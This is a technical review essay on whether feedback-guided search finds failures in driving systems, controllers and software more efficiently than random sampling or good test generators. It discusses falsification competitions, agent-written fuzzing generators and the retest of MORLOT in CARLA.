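Results on the 20-second speed limit strongly favor guided search. Random sampling found no violations in 15,000 runs (ten trials of 1,500), which puts the failure rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence. CRLFal needed 31 simulations on average to find one. Guided search also does better when the methods are compared by time. In the time OGAN took on this requirement, random sampling could make about 600 runs. At a failure rate of 0.02%, those runs would find a violation 11% of the time, compared with 82% for OGAN.

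CRLFal also did well on the requirements that random sampling could violate. It succeeded in every trial on the same 13, needing fewer simulations than random sampling on ten and more on three. The reductions were large on the harder requirements, but a tester would hardly notice the difference between 12 runs with random sampling and 4 with CRLFal unless each simulation took hours.

Part-X, another guided method in the competition, can also estimate the failure rate, as random sampling does. It divides up the input space and estimates what share of it violates the requirement. On a requirement that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, Part-X found violations in all ten trials but reported a 95% interval from zero to zero, to the precision shown. Random sampling needed an average of 74 runs to find a violation, which suggests a failure rate of about 1.4%. Khandait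 and colleagues refrain from analyzing the Part-X intervals in depth, but at least this one looks wrong.

Even the random baseline isn't fully settled. On the fuel-mixture requirement, random sampling succeeded in 42% of Peltomäki and Porres's attempts, which used 300 runs each, but in none of the competition's ten attempts, which used 1,500. If 300 runs have a 42% chance of success, 1,500 runs have a 93% chance, and the chance of all ten attempts failing would be less than one in a billion. The two groups must have sampled inputs or checked the requirement differently. Guided search would therefore show a much larger gain on this requirement when compared with the competition's baseline than with Peltomäki and Porres's.

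### Which benchmarks remain

Peltomäki and Porres had a rule to exclude any benchmark on which random sampling found a violation within 75 runs in more than half of its attempts. The rule removed nine benchmarks, including five of the transmission requirements. But they applied it unevenly. They kept a requirement on the line of cars even though random sampling found a violation in all 50 attempts, after 23.5 runs on average.

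The rule doesn't change the results on individual requirements, such as OGAN's 82% against random sampling's zero on the speed limit, but it does change the average. Over the 14 requirements kept, OGAN's success rate averages 75% and random sampling's 33%. A method with more than a 50% chance of finding a failure in 75 runs has more than a 94% chance in 300. Adding the nine easy benchmarks back would therefore raise random sampling's average to at least 57% and OGAN's to at most 85%, shrinking the gap from 43 percentage points to 29 or less.

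Peltomäki and Porres say they omitted the nine benchmarks for brevity. A better reason is that benchmarks every method solves can't help anyone choose the best tool for hard problems. But a tester with a new system doesn't yet know whether the problem is hard, and must decide whether to use guidance at all. For that decision, the nine omitted benchmarks are evidence in favor of random sampling. Peltomäki and Porres also dropped two requirements that OGAN couldn't violate and at most one competing tool could, so the selection removed both easy and hard cases.

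*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports running four guided methods only on systems that had never violated their safety requirement in 100 random runs. Some easy cases seem to have slipped through this filter, since all four methods violated several systems' requirements on the first simulation. A system with a 1% failure rate could also easily pass 100 random runs, but 300 random runs would find a violation 95% of the time. The guided methods each got 300 runs and random sampling did not, so the study can't show that guidance was necessary.

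*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selected requirements for which simulated annealing, a guided method, found violations in 55% to 90% of trials. This suited its purpose of comparing two ways of calculating robustness. In a comparison with random sampling, selecting requirements this way would guarantee in advance that the guided method works.

Benchmark designers also influence the result when they set thresholds. When Ernst and colleagues gave the car 30 seconds to reach a speed of 120 and split the input into four segments, random sampling succeeded in 86% of trials. It never succeeded in Peltomäki and Porres's experiments with 20 seconds and six segments. Ernst and colleagues mention that the limit in the fuel-mixture requirement was a compromise between making the problem difficult and leaving violations that tools could find. Benchmarks like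 these can show that guided search outperforms random sampling when failures are rare and the score is informative, but not how often real controllers have such failures.

### No single best tool

Khandait and colleagues found that no tool had a definite advantage over all the others, and the table above shows how uneven the results are. ForeSee usually violated both of the requirements that random sampling failed to violate, but it never violated the requirement on the last two cars, which random sampling violated within about 12 runs.

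Song and colleagues found the same unevenness on a single engine model. With a conventional fuel controller, the two methods from the S-TaLiRo toolbox succeeded in 9 and 11 of 30 trials, and the two from the Breach toolbox succeeded in none. With a neural network controller trained by reinforcement learning, the Breach methods succeeded in 30 and 10 trials, and the S-TaLiRo methods in none.

This weakens the argument for guidance because a reader naturally compares random sampling with the best tool in each row, but a tester has to pick a tool before seeing the row. The comparison is harder still because some tools need tuning for each experiment, while random sampling needs almost none. FlexiFal's developers, for example, set the size of its initial data set by trial and error, keeping it as small as they could while still finding violations. The simulation counts describe the final trials,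 so they apparently leave out the simulations run during tuning.

Khandait and colleagues reply that the tools work in completely different ways, so an engineer should choose the one that fits the problem. An engineer who can't tell which one fits can combine methods, as OGAN already does by starting with 75 random runs. Those runs use 5% of a 1,500-run budget. On each of the nine benchmarks that Peltomäki and Porres dropped, they would more often than not find a failure before the guided part began.

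### Feedback or prior knowledge

A guided tool can also beat random sampling because of what its developers built into it. Ernst and colleagues' tree search tries simple, extreme inputs first, such as full throttle and no brake held for a long time, and moves to finer settings only as these run out. Full throttle with no brake violates the speed limit, and they credit the quick success on that requirement to this ordering. Robustness also guides the search, because two of the four rules for choosing the next segment favor low robustness values. But they did not run the search without those two rules, so it is unknown how much feedback contributed to the 350 out of 350 result. They think the method works because violations tend to fill a sizable part of the input space, a condition under which a well-chosen random generator would also do well.

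ATheNA minimizes a weighted average of robustness and a handwritten score. For the competition, its developers wrote the scores by reverse-engineering each model. For one requirement on first gear, they gave robustness no weight and rewarded inputs whose throttle starts near 35%, drops to 0%, then rises to 50%. That score nearly specifies the failing input, so a success there is evidence of the engineer's knowledge more than of the value of robustness. The fair baseline would be random sampling from throttle settings near those values.

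The developers could fairly answer that they designed ATheNA for engineers who know their system, and that the report lists every handwritten score. Such knowledge can help a lot. In the 2023 competition, ATheNA found a violation of the F-16 requirement in all ten trials, after 151 simulations on average. OGAN later found one in seven of ten trials under the same limit, averaging 612 simulations. But such knowledge doesn't always help. On the first-gear requirement with fixed input signals, ATheNA needed 86 simulations, while plain random sampling needed 20.

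The most striking case is GLLMPro, a new entrant in 2026 that uses a language model, an August 2025 version of GPT-5, to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the input signals, and the robustness of earlier runs. On the 20-second speed limit, GLLMPro succeeded on its first simulation in all ten trials. Feedback can't explain this result because there were no earlier runs to learn from. The model presumably relied on prior knowledge that a car goes fastest with the throttle open and the brake released. On the harder requirement that combines a speed limit of 50 with slow engine speeds, GLLMPro succeeded in nine trials and needed 317 simulations on average, so it had many earlier results to use.

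Testers can also use feedback to train a generator of test inputs. Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, trained a network called WOGAN to produce many different violations of a requirement, since several examples help engineers find the cause. Inputs from the trained network had much lower robustness than uniform random inputs and were typically just as varied. The training is guided search, but once it ends, testers can generate as many inputs as they need without further feedback.

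## The case for better test generators without feedback

GLLMPro's first run produced a speed-limit violation because its language model already contained knowledge of how cars work. People who hold the third position think this is common, and that much of what researchers credit to search comes from knowledge built into the generator. If they are right, a guided method has to beat independent draws from the best generator available, which is much harder than beating uniform random sampling.

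*Prior knowledge* means everything that shaped the generator before the first test run, and *feedback* means the use of test results to change later tests. The engineer who drew delays between 48 and 50 seconds used only prior knowledge, which raised the hit rate from 2% to 50%. Feedback could then at most double it, since a hit rate can't exceed 100%. In general, if a share *q* of independent draws from a generator fail, feedback can multiply the hit rate by at most 1/*q*. For the uniform draw the limit is 50, so a guided search can show a much larger improvement over uniform sampling than over the engineer's generator.

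The limit applies to the number of failures, not their variety. If the agent also fails on customer names with apostrophes, a generator that never writes an apostrophe will never find that defect. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 52 tools for fuzzing computer hardware, points out that choosing more cleverly among the generator's outputs doesn't help.

A generator can guard against a wrong guess about the defect by using a small share *ε* of its draws for plain random sampling. Its hit rate is then at least *ε* times the failure rate. With *ε* at one tenth, the expected wait is at most ten times as long as with random sampling alone, even if the guess is completely wrong. Chip testers do something similar. They commonly draw inputs at random within rules that engineers write. For one access-control circuit that Abarajithan and colleagues describe, 98% of the weight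 goes to addresses in or near a chosen range and 2% to the extremes of the address space.

### Generators written by coding agents

Some well-known test tools already rely on a generator alone, without coverage guidance or mutation. CSmith generates valid C programs to test compilers, and SQLancer generates queries that fit the database's structure. Each took a lot of work to build and suits only one kind of target. Vikram tested whether a coding agent could build such generators, and whether coverage guidance would still help the resulting generators.

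The system, Gentoo, gives an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a terminal and the source code of a Java library. For up to an hour, the agent reads the code, writes a generator, tries it in two-minute fuzzing sessions, inspects the resulting inputs and revises it. In the plain version, the agent sees only the fuzzer's statistics and the inputs. In two others, it also sees how often the inputs satisfy the conditions that guard the most code, which helps it decide what to add. For example, in a compiler for ChocoPy, a small dialect of Python, 822 inputs reached the type check for the plus sign, but only 24 took the branch for joining lists with different element types. A generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on the version.

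Vikram compared 101 of these generators with human-written ones from earlier research on seven libraries. Each generator ran for three hours with independent draws and three hours with Zest, a coverage-guided fuzzer. Zest stores the random choices behind each input as a string of bytes and mutates that string.

| Generator | Average change in branch coverage from guidance | Libraries with a significant gain |
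|---|---|---|
| Human-written | +40% | 7 of 7 |
| Agent, plain version | −0.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Agent, conditions ranked by program analysis | +0.8% | 0 of 7 |
| Agent, conditions ranked by the agent | +2.0% | 0 of 7 |

Guidance helped the human-written generators most when they had little knowledge of valid inputs built in. For a library that decompresses BZip2 files, the human-written generator produced random bytes, and guidance raised its coverage by 229% as the fuzzer pieced together a valid file. The agent's generator wrote the header, checksums and coding tables, so its files were valid from the start. The human-written generator for the ChocoPy compiler already kept track of declared classes and let new ones inherit from them, and guidance raised its coverage by only 3%.

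The best agent-written generator covered more code than the human-written one on six of the seven libraries, and significantly more on four. The exception was BCEL, which reads compiled Java files. The agents' generators covered 54% less there because they assembled files byte by byte, and the parser rejected many of them. The human-written generator called the library's own functions for building such files. Coverage guidance didn't significantly improve the agents' generators on BCEL either, so a generator that doesn't benefit from guidance isn't necessarily good.

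The way Zest alters inputs may be part of the reason. Changing a byte early in the string can change every choice that follows, so a small mutation may produce a completely different input. *NecoFuzz* (2025), which tests software for running virtual machines inside other virtual machines, had the opposite problem. It rounds each input to a nearby valid state and then inserts a few invalid values. Many of the small changes guided by coverage feedback rounded to the same state, and trying a wide range of states gave better coverage. In both cases, the feedback worked through small mutations. A language model that reads test results and writes new tests might make better use of feedback.

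Vikram measured branch coverage, not bugs, and five repetitions per setting are too few to rule out a gain of 1% or 2%. The agents also used feedback while writing, which is a bigger problem for the third position. In the two versions with reports on conditions, later drafts covered more than the first draft in 74% of runs, and one revision of the BZip2 generator raised coverage by 88%. But the median improvement was only 11% to 12%, so a typical first draft already reached about 90% of the later coverage. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading the code, while trial runs added a useful amount and guidance after that added almost nothing.

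### Independent sampling against program evolution

Researchers have made a similar comparison for language models that write programs to solve problems. Systems such as AlphaEvolve and the open-source ShinkaEvolve keep a pool of programs, score them and ask a model to improve the better ones. The simplest alternative is to give a model the same prompt many times and keep the best program. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this alternative on nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It reported that this independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them.

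The margin shrank in a later and fuller version, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). With $20 per problem and similar prompts for every method, independent sampling beat evolution on two of the nine problems and tied on two. A sequential baseline beat evolution on four and tied on two. This baseline shows the model three programs and their scores, chosen at random from the programs in the previous batch that ran successfully. It is therefore a mild form of guided search, though it never favors the programs with the best scores. Simple baselines still match or beat evolution on most of the problems, but fully independent sampling no longer does. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so luck could account for a difference of one or two problems.

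Reformulating a problem mattered more than the choice of search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Knowledge in the prompt also helped. Given a function that computes the largest possible radii for a set of circle centers, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing. But a hint that suits one method can hurt another. Both baselines produced worse packings with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt than with a prompt that had no hints.

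Other studies of program search support using feedback. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) compared four evolutionary methods on four problems with nine language models and concluded that evolutionary search is important. In *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026), removing structured feedback cut performance by 31% on circle packing and by 11% to 28% on three other problems, leaving the system little better than random selection.

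Gideoni and colleagues also found a case where feedback is necessary. In machine-learning competitions, the model's first programs almost never ran without errors, so even the independent baseline had to debug each program using its error messages. Even with this debugging, it matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such tasks, in only two of ten competitions, while the sequential baseline did so in six. Feedback seems to help most when first attempts rarely work.

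These experiments are about finding solutions, and there are reasons to expect feedback to be either more or less useful for finding failures. On the mathematical problems, every working program received an exact score, yet these scores helped evolution little. A tester whose oracle reports only pass or fail learns less from each run, so feedback should help even less.

On the other hand, a language model's training data includes a lot about circle packing but nothing about a time limit in a company's private agent. If the tester can't give the model the agent's code, only test runs can reveal the limit. Sampling a program cost a cent or two, but running an agent can be expensive enough to justify spending more on choosing each test. The tie between sampling and evolution may therefore not hold in failure search, but testers should still compare a language-model search with independent samples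 from the same model and prompt.

### Failures that prior knowledge misses

*Triggering the Inevitable* (Girma, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, gives the clearest case against relying on prior knowledge. It studies robot control systems in which a failure may occur only once in 100 million runs. A language model that had a full description of the failure but could not run anything never triggered a timing-dependent failure in the ConveyorBelt environment. But an agent that could run and revise its attempts produced a search that triggered the failure on the first run for all 15 random seeds in each of three environments, as reliably as a method with access to the internal code.

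The single run doesn't include the work of developing the search. Girma treats this as one-time work, which the search makes up for within one seed on ConveyorBelt and within five in another environment. The agent's search is also close to a very good generator, since it no longer needs a series of failed runs to reach the failure. Both the thesis and Vikram's study therefore indicate that feedback can be valuable while an agent is writing a generator. Girma's agent also had a specific failure to look for, unlike a tester searching for unknown defects.

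Prior knowledge can also produce many failures of a narrow kind. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* compared 10,000 configurations that GPT-4o proposed for each environment with 10,000 from the paper's tool, AIProbe. AIProbe uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each parameter into equal slices and draws from every slice. Neither method used feedback. The table shows the number of failures and how GPT-4o's coverage of possible states compared with AIProbe's.

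| Environment | Failures, AIProbe | Failures, GPT-4o | GPT-4o's coverage relative to AIProbe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 483 | 4,890 | 1% |
| Three agents sharing a space | 139 | 137 | 100% |
| Flappy Bird | 1,238 | 7,885 | 62% |
| Grid with lava | 6,815 | 8,793 | 107% |
| Two-legged walker | 7,880 | 8,101 | 80% |

GPT-4o found about ten times as many failures in collision avoidance, but they came from a tiny part of the space, so many may share a cause. The Flappy Bird result is less certain because another table in the same paper lists 7,992 failures for AIProbe there, which would erase GPT-4o's lead.

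The counts also include tasks that no agent could complete. On the lava grid, all 6,815 of AIProbe's failures were tasks with no safe path to the goal. GPT-4o's prompt asked for likely failures, and blocking the goal is an easy way to produce one. A generator meant to find defects needs a check that each task can be completed.

AIProbe also found more distinct failures than two guided fuzzers, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, in four of the five environments, even though the fuzzers had 12 hours per seed and tried many more configurations. On the walker, AIProbe found 7,880 distinct failures and the better fuzzer found 658. These results don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the fuzzers mutated their own starting configurations and so the generators differed too. The walker fell in 79% of AIProbe's configurations, which suggests that AIProbe simply generated terrain that was harder to walk on.

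Comparisons that favor feedback can also mix its effect with that of the test generator. *GoldenFuzz* (2025), a coverage-guided fuzzer for processors, eventually reached higher coverage than Cascade, an earlier tool whose coverage leveled off sooner. Cascade writes valid programs by random rules and doesn't learn from past runs, according to *HiFuzz* (2026). But the two tools also build their test programs differently, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

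### Separating prior knowledge from feedback

An experiment can separate the effect of feedback from that of the generator by running the same generator with and without feedback, on the same agent and with the same oracle and budget. Repeating the experiment with a weak generator shows whether the value of feedback depends on the generator. Vikram's comparison of human-written and agent-written generators comes close to this design.

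For the report-writing agent, a language model could propose configurations from the same prompt in both conditions, with the results of earlier runs added in only one. Reading those results uses tokens, so the condition without feedback should get extra runs until both have used the same number of tokens. If the comparison includes uniform random sampling, any trial runs used to write the generator should also count toward the budget.

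Adding earlier results to a prompt also reminds the model which tests it has already tried, and it may do better because it stops repeating itself. A third condition can check this by listing the earlier tests without their outcomes. If the model finds as many failures this way as it does with full feedback, the improvement came from variety rather than from learning where the agent fails.

The form of the feedback also matters. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) tested deep-learning software and got 4.78% more code coverage and found more bugs when one language model summarized the feedback before another used it. An experiment that gives the model raw logs and finds no benefit from feedback may only have presented the feedback badly.

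*Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) uses this kind of control for agents that write software. It keeps the task text, hidden evaluator, tools, models and run budget the same, and changes only whether the agent can build and test its work before submitting it.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) applies a similar control to failures in driving software. It prompts six language models to write one new scenario for each of 30 known failures, which gives 180 scenarios per method. One method provides only a summary of the original scenario and a label for the fault, while the other adds structured evidence about the cause and the critical moment. The evidence raised the number of scenarios that triggered a failure from 87 to 94, and the number in which manual review confirmed the same cause from 53 to 65. If the evidence made no difference, a gap in confirmed causes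 at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time. The advantage was clearer under a looser standard for matching the cause (p = 0.011). Even the prompt without the evidence included some information from the known failure, and 48% of its scenarios triggered a failure, so the evidence could at most have roughly doubled the number of failures.

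## Driving simulators: a guided method retested against random

A comparison of two search methods is fair only if both use the same oracle. In one prominent test of driving software, guided search and random sampling apparently used different oracles, and the guided method's advantage disappeared once other researchers corrected this.

Driving simulators seem well suited to guided search, because each drive takes minutes and the distance to other road users is an obvious fitness measure. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, used the open-source driving simulator CARLA to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and laser-scanner data. TransFuser was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on one of CARLA's leaderboards.

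The tests used three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each had a car in front of TransFuser's car and a pedestrian nearby. TransFuser had to meet six requirements: stay in lane, avoid hitting other vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, arrive on time, and obey traffic lights. At every simulation step, the tester could make one small change, such as adjusting the front car's throttle by 0.1 or its steering by 0.01, turning the pedestrian slightly, or adding a little fog. A configuration was the whole sequence of up to 2,500 changes.

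### How MORLOT chooses an action

Ul Haq and colleagues' method, MORLOT, builds the sequence during the drive with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Q-learning keeps a table with a row for each state of the environment and a column for each action. Each entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action the method observes a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, and corrects the entry:

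*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where the maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in the new state. The learning rate α was 0.01, so each correction moves the entry 1% of the way to its new target. The discount factor γ was 0.9, so a reward loses 10% of its value for every step of delay.

MORLOT keeps one such table for each of the six requirements. The tables can disagree about what to do next, so it needs a rule for choosing between them:

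1. Observe the state, which consists of 19 numbers describing the two cars, the pedestrian and the weather.
2. With probability ε, take a random action. This probability falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour run.
3. Otherwise, find the requirement that earned the highest reward at the previous step, ignoring those already violated. Take the action with the highest value in that requirement's table.
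4. Update all six tables.

For most requirements, the reward is 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance from a violation on a scale from 0 to 1. A violation earns 1,000,000. If *d* is 0.1 for hitting the front car and 0.25 for hitting the pedestrian, the rewards are 10 and 4, so MORLOT uses the table for vehicle collisions. The red-light requirement gives a reward only when it is violated.

Ul Haq and colleagues gave each method ten four-hour runs on each route. MORLOT caused violations of more of the six requirements than random sampling did. Counting ties as half, a MORLOT run beat a random run in 91% of pairings on the straight road, 99% on the left turn and 94% on the right turn. The difference was largest for collisions with the front car, which MORLOT caused in 22 of its 30 runs and random sampling caused in none. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the front car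 well enough to cause these collisions, for instance by making it stop abruptly and drift out of the camera's view.

They also ran two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, which fix the whole sequence before the drive and get a score only after it. Neither did significantly better than random sampling on any route, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right turn.

### The same detection for both methods

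Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random sampling with 20 runs per route. They found an initially undocumented setting in the published code that changes how the program detects violations. By default, the random baseline relied only on the calculated distance between objects and recorded a collision only if that distance reached zero. Changing the setting lets it use the simulator's collision and lane sensors.

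The distance often stayed just above zero when two objects touched, so the logs contained many crashes that the sensors caught and the distance check missed. MORLOT did not have this problem, because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor reported a violation. Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran the random baseline with and without this adjustment. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run.

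| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same detection, MORLOT and random sampling were statistically indistinguishable in how many requirements they violated and how quickly. The distance-only baseline matched the original results, which suggests that the original random baseline ran with the default setting.

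The collisions that only MORLOT had seemed able to cause were common. Random sampling with sensors averaged 1.50 collisions with the front car per run on the straight road, 9.20 on the left turn and 0.45 on the right turn, while MORLOT averaged 1.40, 9.60 and 0.60. The distance-only baseline recorded none on any route, as in the original study.

Changing the oracle multiplied random sampling's failure count by 2.8 to 4.8. That is more than many guided methods gain from their guidance, so a small difference in how failures are detected can easily make a search look successful. The error was also hard to notice because the result came with a sensible explanation. On the left turn, the baseline never found a kind of failure that the new method found in every run. A gap like that is a reason to check the oracle before attributing the result to the search. The safest remedy is to record every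 run and apply one checker to all the records afterward, much as the falsification competition's organizer re-runs the inputs that participants submit.

The problem may extend to the evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST. They also recorded no collisions with the front car in 30 runs each, although random actions regularly cause such collisions. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun these two methods, so the original finding that they failed to beat random sampling is also in doubt.

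### Why the value tables did not help

Equal detection explains why MORLOT lost its lead, but not why thousands of rewards taught it so little. Giamattei and colleagues found two causes.

First, the same state almost never came up twice. A Q-table entry affects a decision only when the search returns to that exact state, and two states that differ in the last decimal place count as different. Ul Haq and colleagues had described rounding the values and dividing the road into a grid, but the code joined the 19 continuous values into one string and used that string as the row's name. When Giamattei and colleagues counted the rows during further runs, the table grew almost linearly with the number of steps, which means MORLOT hardly ever used the values it had stored.

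Rounding alone might not have been enough to make the guided method work. In the original description, rain and fog can each take 41 values and the light source can take 61 positions, which gives 102,541 combinations before counting any cars or pedestrians. A simulation took about five minutes on average, so a four-hour run fits about 48 simulations, or at most 120,000 steps.

The second cause is the rule for choosing a table. MORLOT first violated the requirements that were easy to violate, such as not hitting the front car or the pedestrian on the straight road. It then chose the remaining requirement with the highest reward, which was often the one against hitting fixed objects. This reward averaged 6.8, compared with 1.7 for leaving the lane and 0.8 for failing to arrive, because TransFuser regularly passes fairly close to signs and traffic lights, which is a normal part of driving. MORLOT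 spent the rest of its budget on this requirement, but no method made TransFuser hit a fixed object in any run of either study.

Ul Haq and colleagues designed MORLOT partly to avoid wasting a budget on requirements that cannot be violated. The rule fails because rewards for different requirements are not comparable. A high reward shows that a distance is small, but it is a poor indicator of how likely that distance is to reach zero.

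Two other rewards gave poor guidance too. The reward for failing to arrive starts high and falls as the car makes progress, almost regardless of what the tester does. The traffic-light reward has no gradient, like the flat branches in Java code.

### A deep network and a misleading reward

Giamattei and colleagues then tried to give reinforcement learning a better chance. They dropped five requirements and kept only the one against hitting the car in front, which was hard but possible to violate on every route. They also replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the state. Such a network gives similar estimates for similar states, so it can apply what it learned in one state to others like it.

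They compared this deep Q-network with ordinary Q-learning and random sampling, again with 20 four-hour runs per route. The network caused about twice as many collisions as random sampling on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. On the straight road, it also found its first collision about an hour earlier on average. Ordinary Q-learning remained indistinguishable from random sampling on all three routes, so concentrating on one requirement was not enough to improve on random sampling. The deep Q-network seems to have done better on two of the routes because it could generalize between states.

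The reward caused the failure on the left turn. The network controlled the front car and received up to 100 per step for keeping it close to TransFuser's car. It learned to steer the front car backward toward TransFuser's. The average distance between the cars shrank over the four hours, as intended, but they rarely collided.

A collision still gave a reward of 1,000,000, but discounting quickly reduces the value of distant rewards. At MORLOT's discount factor of 0.9, receiving 100 at every step forever has a discounted value of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, while a certain collision 66 steps away has a discounted value of 1,000,000 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 955. If the deep Q-network discounted at a similar rate, staying close would have had a higher value than setting up a crash that far ahead. Setting up a crash takes time because each action moves the steering by only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so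 turning it halfway to one side takes 50 steps.

On the right turn, the same reward led to crashes. The network steered the front car into roadside obstacles, leaving its tail in the lane, and TransFuser drove into it. On the straight road, the network caused crashes in the same way, although the average distance did not fall there, perhaps because the large reward for a collision had more influence. The two successes are less independent than they look, because the right-turn route begins with a long straight stretch and all the recorded crashes happened before the turn.

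Random sampling did well on the left turn by accident. Only 4 of the 17 actions control the front car's throttle or steering, and random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. After 100 random steps, the steering has typically moved by about 0.03, compared with 1 for a tester that always steers the same way, so the randomly controlled car drives nearly straight. On the left turn, an obstacle is directly ahead at the start of the curve. The car hits it, stops partly in the lane and causes a collision.

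This also makes the random baseline unnecessarily weak on the other routes. Giamattei and colleagues suggest that future reinforcement-learning testers hold each action for several steps or choose whole maneuvers, such as changing lanes. Random sampling could do the same. A random tester that sometimes steers firmly to one side for two seconds might find many of the roadside crashes that the deep Q-network had to learn to cause, and it would be a better generator in the sense Vikram and others mean. Nobody in this exchange compared feedback with such a generator, so the doubling shows only that feedback beats small, independent random changes.

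The results on the three routes fit the view that guidance helps when failures are rare. If a four-hour run has about 48 simulations, random sampling caused a collision with the front car in roughly one simulation in 5 on the left turn, one in 32 on the straight road and one in 107 on the right turn. The deep Q-network did worse than random sampling on the left turn and better on the other two routes. But three routes are a small sample, and the position of one obstacle explains the left-turn result at least as well as the frequency of failures does.

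The crashes had much the same immediate cause whichever method produced them. The front car stopped partly in the lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. Twice as many collisions may therefore mean only that the same weakness was found twice as often.

### Other driving studies with a random arm

*DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) gives further evidence that the choice of reward matters. It also used a deep Q-network, to test Apollo, an industrial driving system, on four roads under four sets of real weather data from San Francisco. DeepQTest caused more collisions than random sampling and a greedy strategy, and in less time. Lu and colleagues trained a version with each of three rewards, based on distance to obstacles, time to collision and sudden changes in acceleration. Time to collision did best overall. It accounts for speed as well as distance, so two cars traveling a meter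 apart at the same speed don't count as about to crash. The best version triggered realistic collisions faster than DeepCollision, an earlier method that bases its reward on the probability of a collision, the kind of reward Giamattei and colleagues suggest.

*From Particles to Perils* (2026) notes that time to collision becomes undefined or unstable when road users are not closing in on each other, or when pedestrians, cyclists and merging cars are involved. Its method, PToP, trains a surrogate model on a score that combines distance, heading and closing speed. PToP first spreads out the starting positions of surrounding traffic, then moves them toward places the surrogate predicts to be dangerous while keeping them apart. A second guided method steers the traffic during the drive.

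One of the baselines, KING, uses the same steering method but starts from random scenes. Comparing against it therefore measures the effect of guiding the starting scene, but none of the baselines is purely random. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Apollo violated a safety rule on four CARLA maps, averaged over four repetitions of 400 runs.

| Choice of starting scenes | Town 1 | Town 4 | Town 7 | Town 10 |
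|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.00 | 15.19 | 26.13 | 17.13 |
| Genetic search | 20.69 | 14.38 | 27.25 | 18.51 |
| PToP without spreading | 20.21 | 15.06 | 27.19 | 16.25 |
| Full PToP | 23.06 | 18.31 | 30.13 | 19.81 |

Full PToP's hit rate was 10% to 21% higher than that of random starting scenes. With only four repetitions, the difference is clearly significant only in Town 4, and the published statistical test for Town 1 gives a result in the opposite direction from the averages. Genetic search did no better than random starts overall, with better results on two maps and worse results on two.

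In the third row, the surrogate still guides the search, but the starting scenes are random instead of spread out, and the gain disappears. Spreading tests out, the idea behind adaptive random testing, was therefore necessary for PToP's advantage. The experiments don't show whether it would have been sufficient, because no arm spreads out the starting scenes without then modifying them.

In other recent studies, the "random" baseline shares much of the guided method's procedure. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the guided method predicts which moments of a drive are nearly dangerous and then tries many small changes around them. The random baseline makes the same kind of changes around a randomly chosen moment. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the random baseline picks and alters tests from a stored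 collection without using feedback. Both designs isolate the effect of guided selection well, but neither baseline draws complete configurations independently, so neither is a substitute for ordinary random sampling. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that PAFOT, a fuzzer, did better than random testing in CARLA.

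Some studies compare guided methods only with each other. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) address the problem MORLOT failed to solve, that of testing several requirements together. They compared a deep Q-network trained on the average of the requirements' rewards with one that keeps the rewards separate and varies their weights. The two were about equally effective in many cases. Separate rewards tended to produce more violations and a wider range of scenarios, while the average produced more severe violations.

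In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 studies, including the original MORLOT study, to 21 practitioners at a car company. In their summary of MORLOT, they recommend targeting the unviolated requirement closest to violation to find failures efficiently, although Giamattei and colleagues had found that this rule wasted the budget. The practitioners found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic, and they wanted a common framework for comparing test methods.

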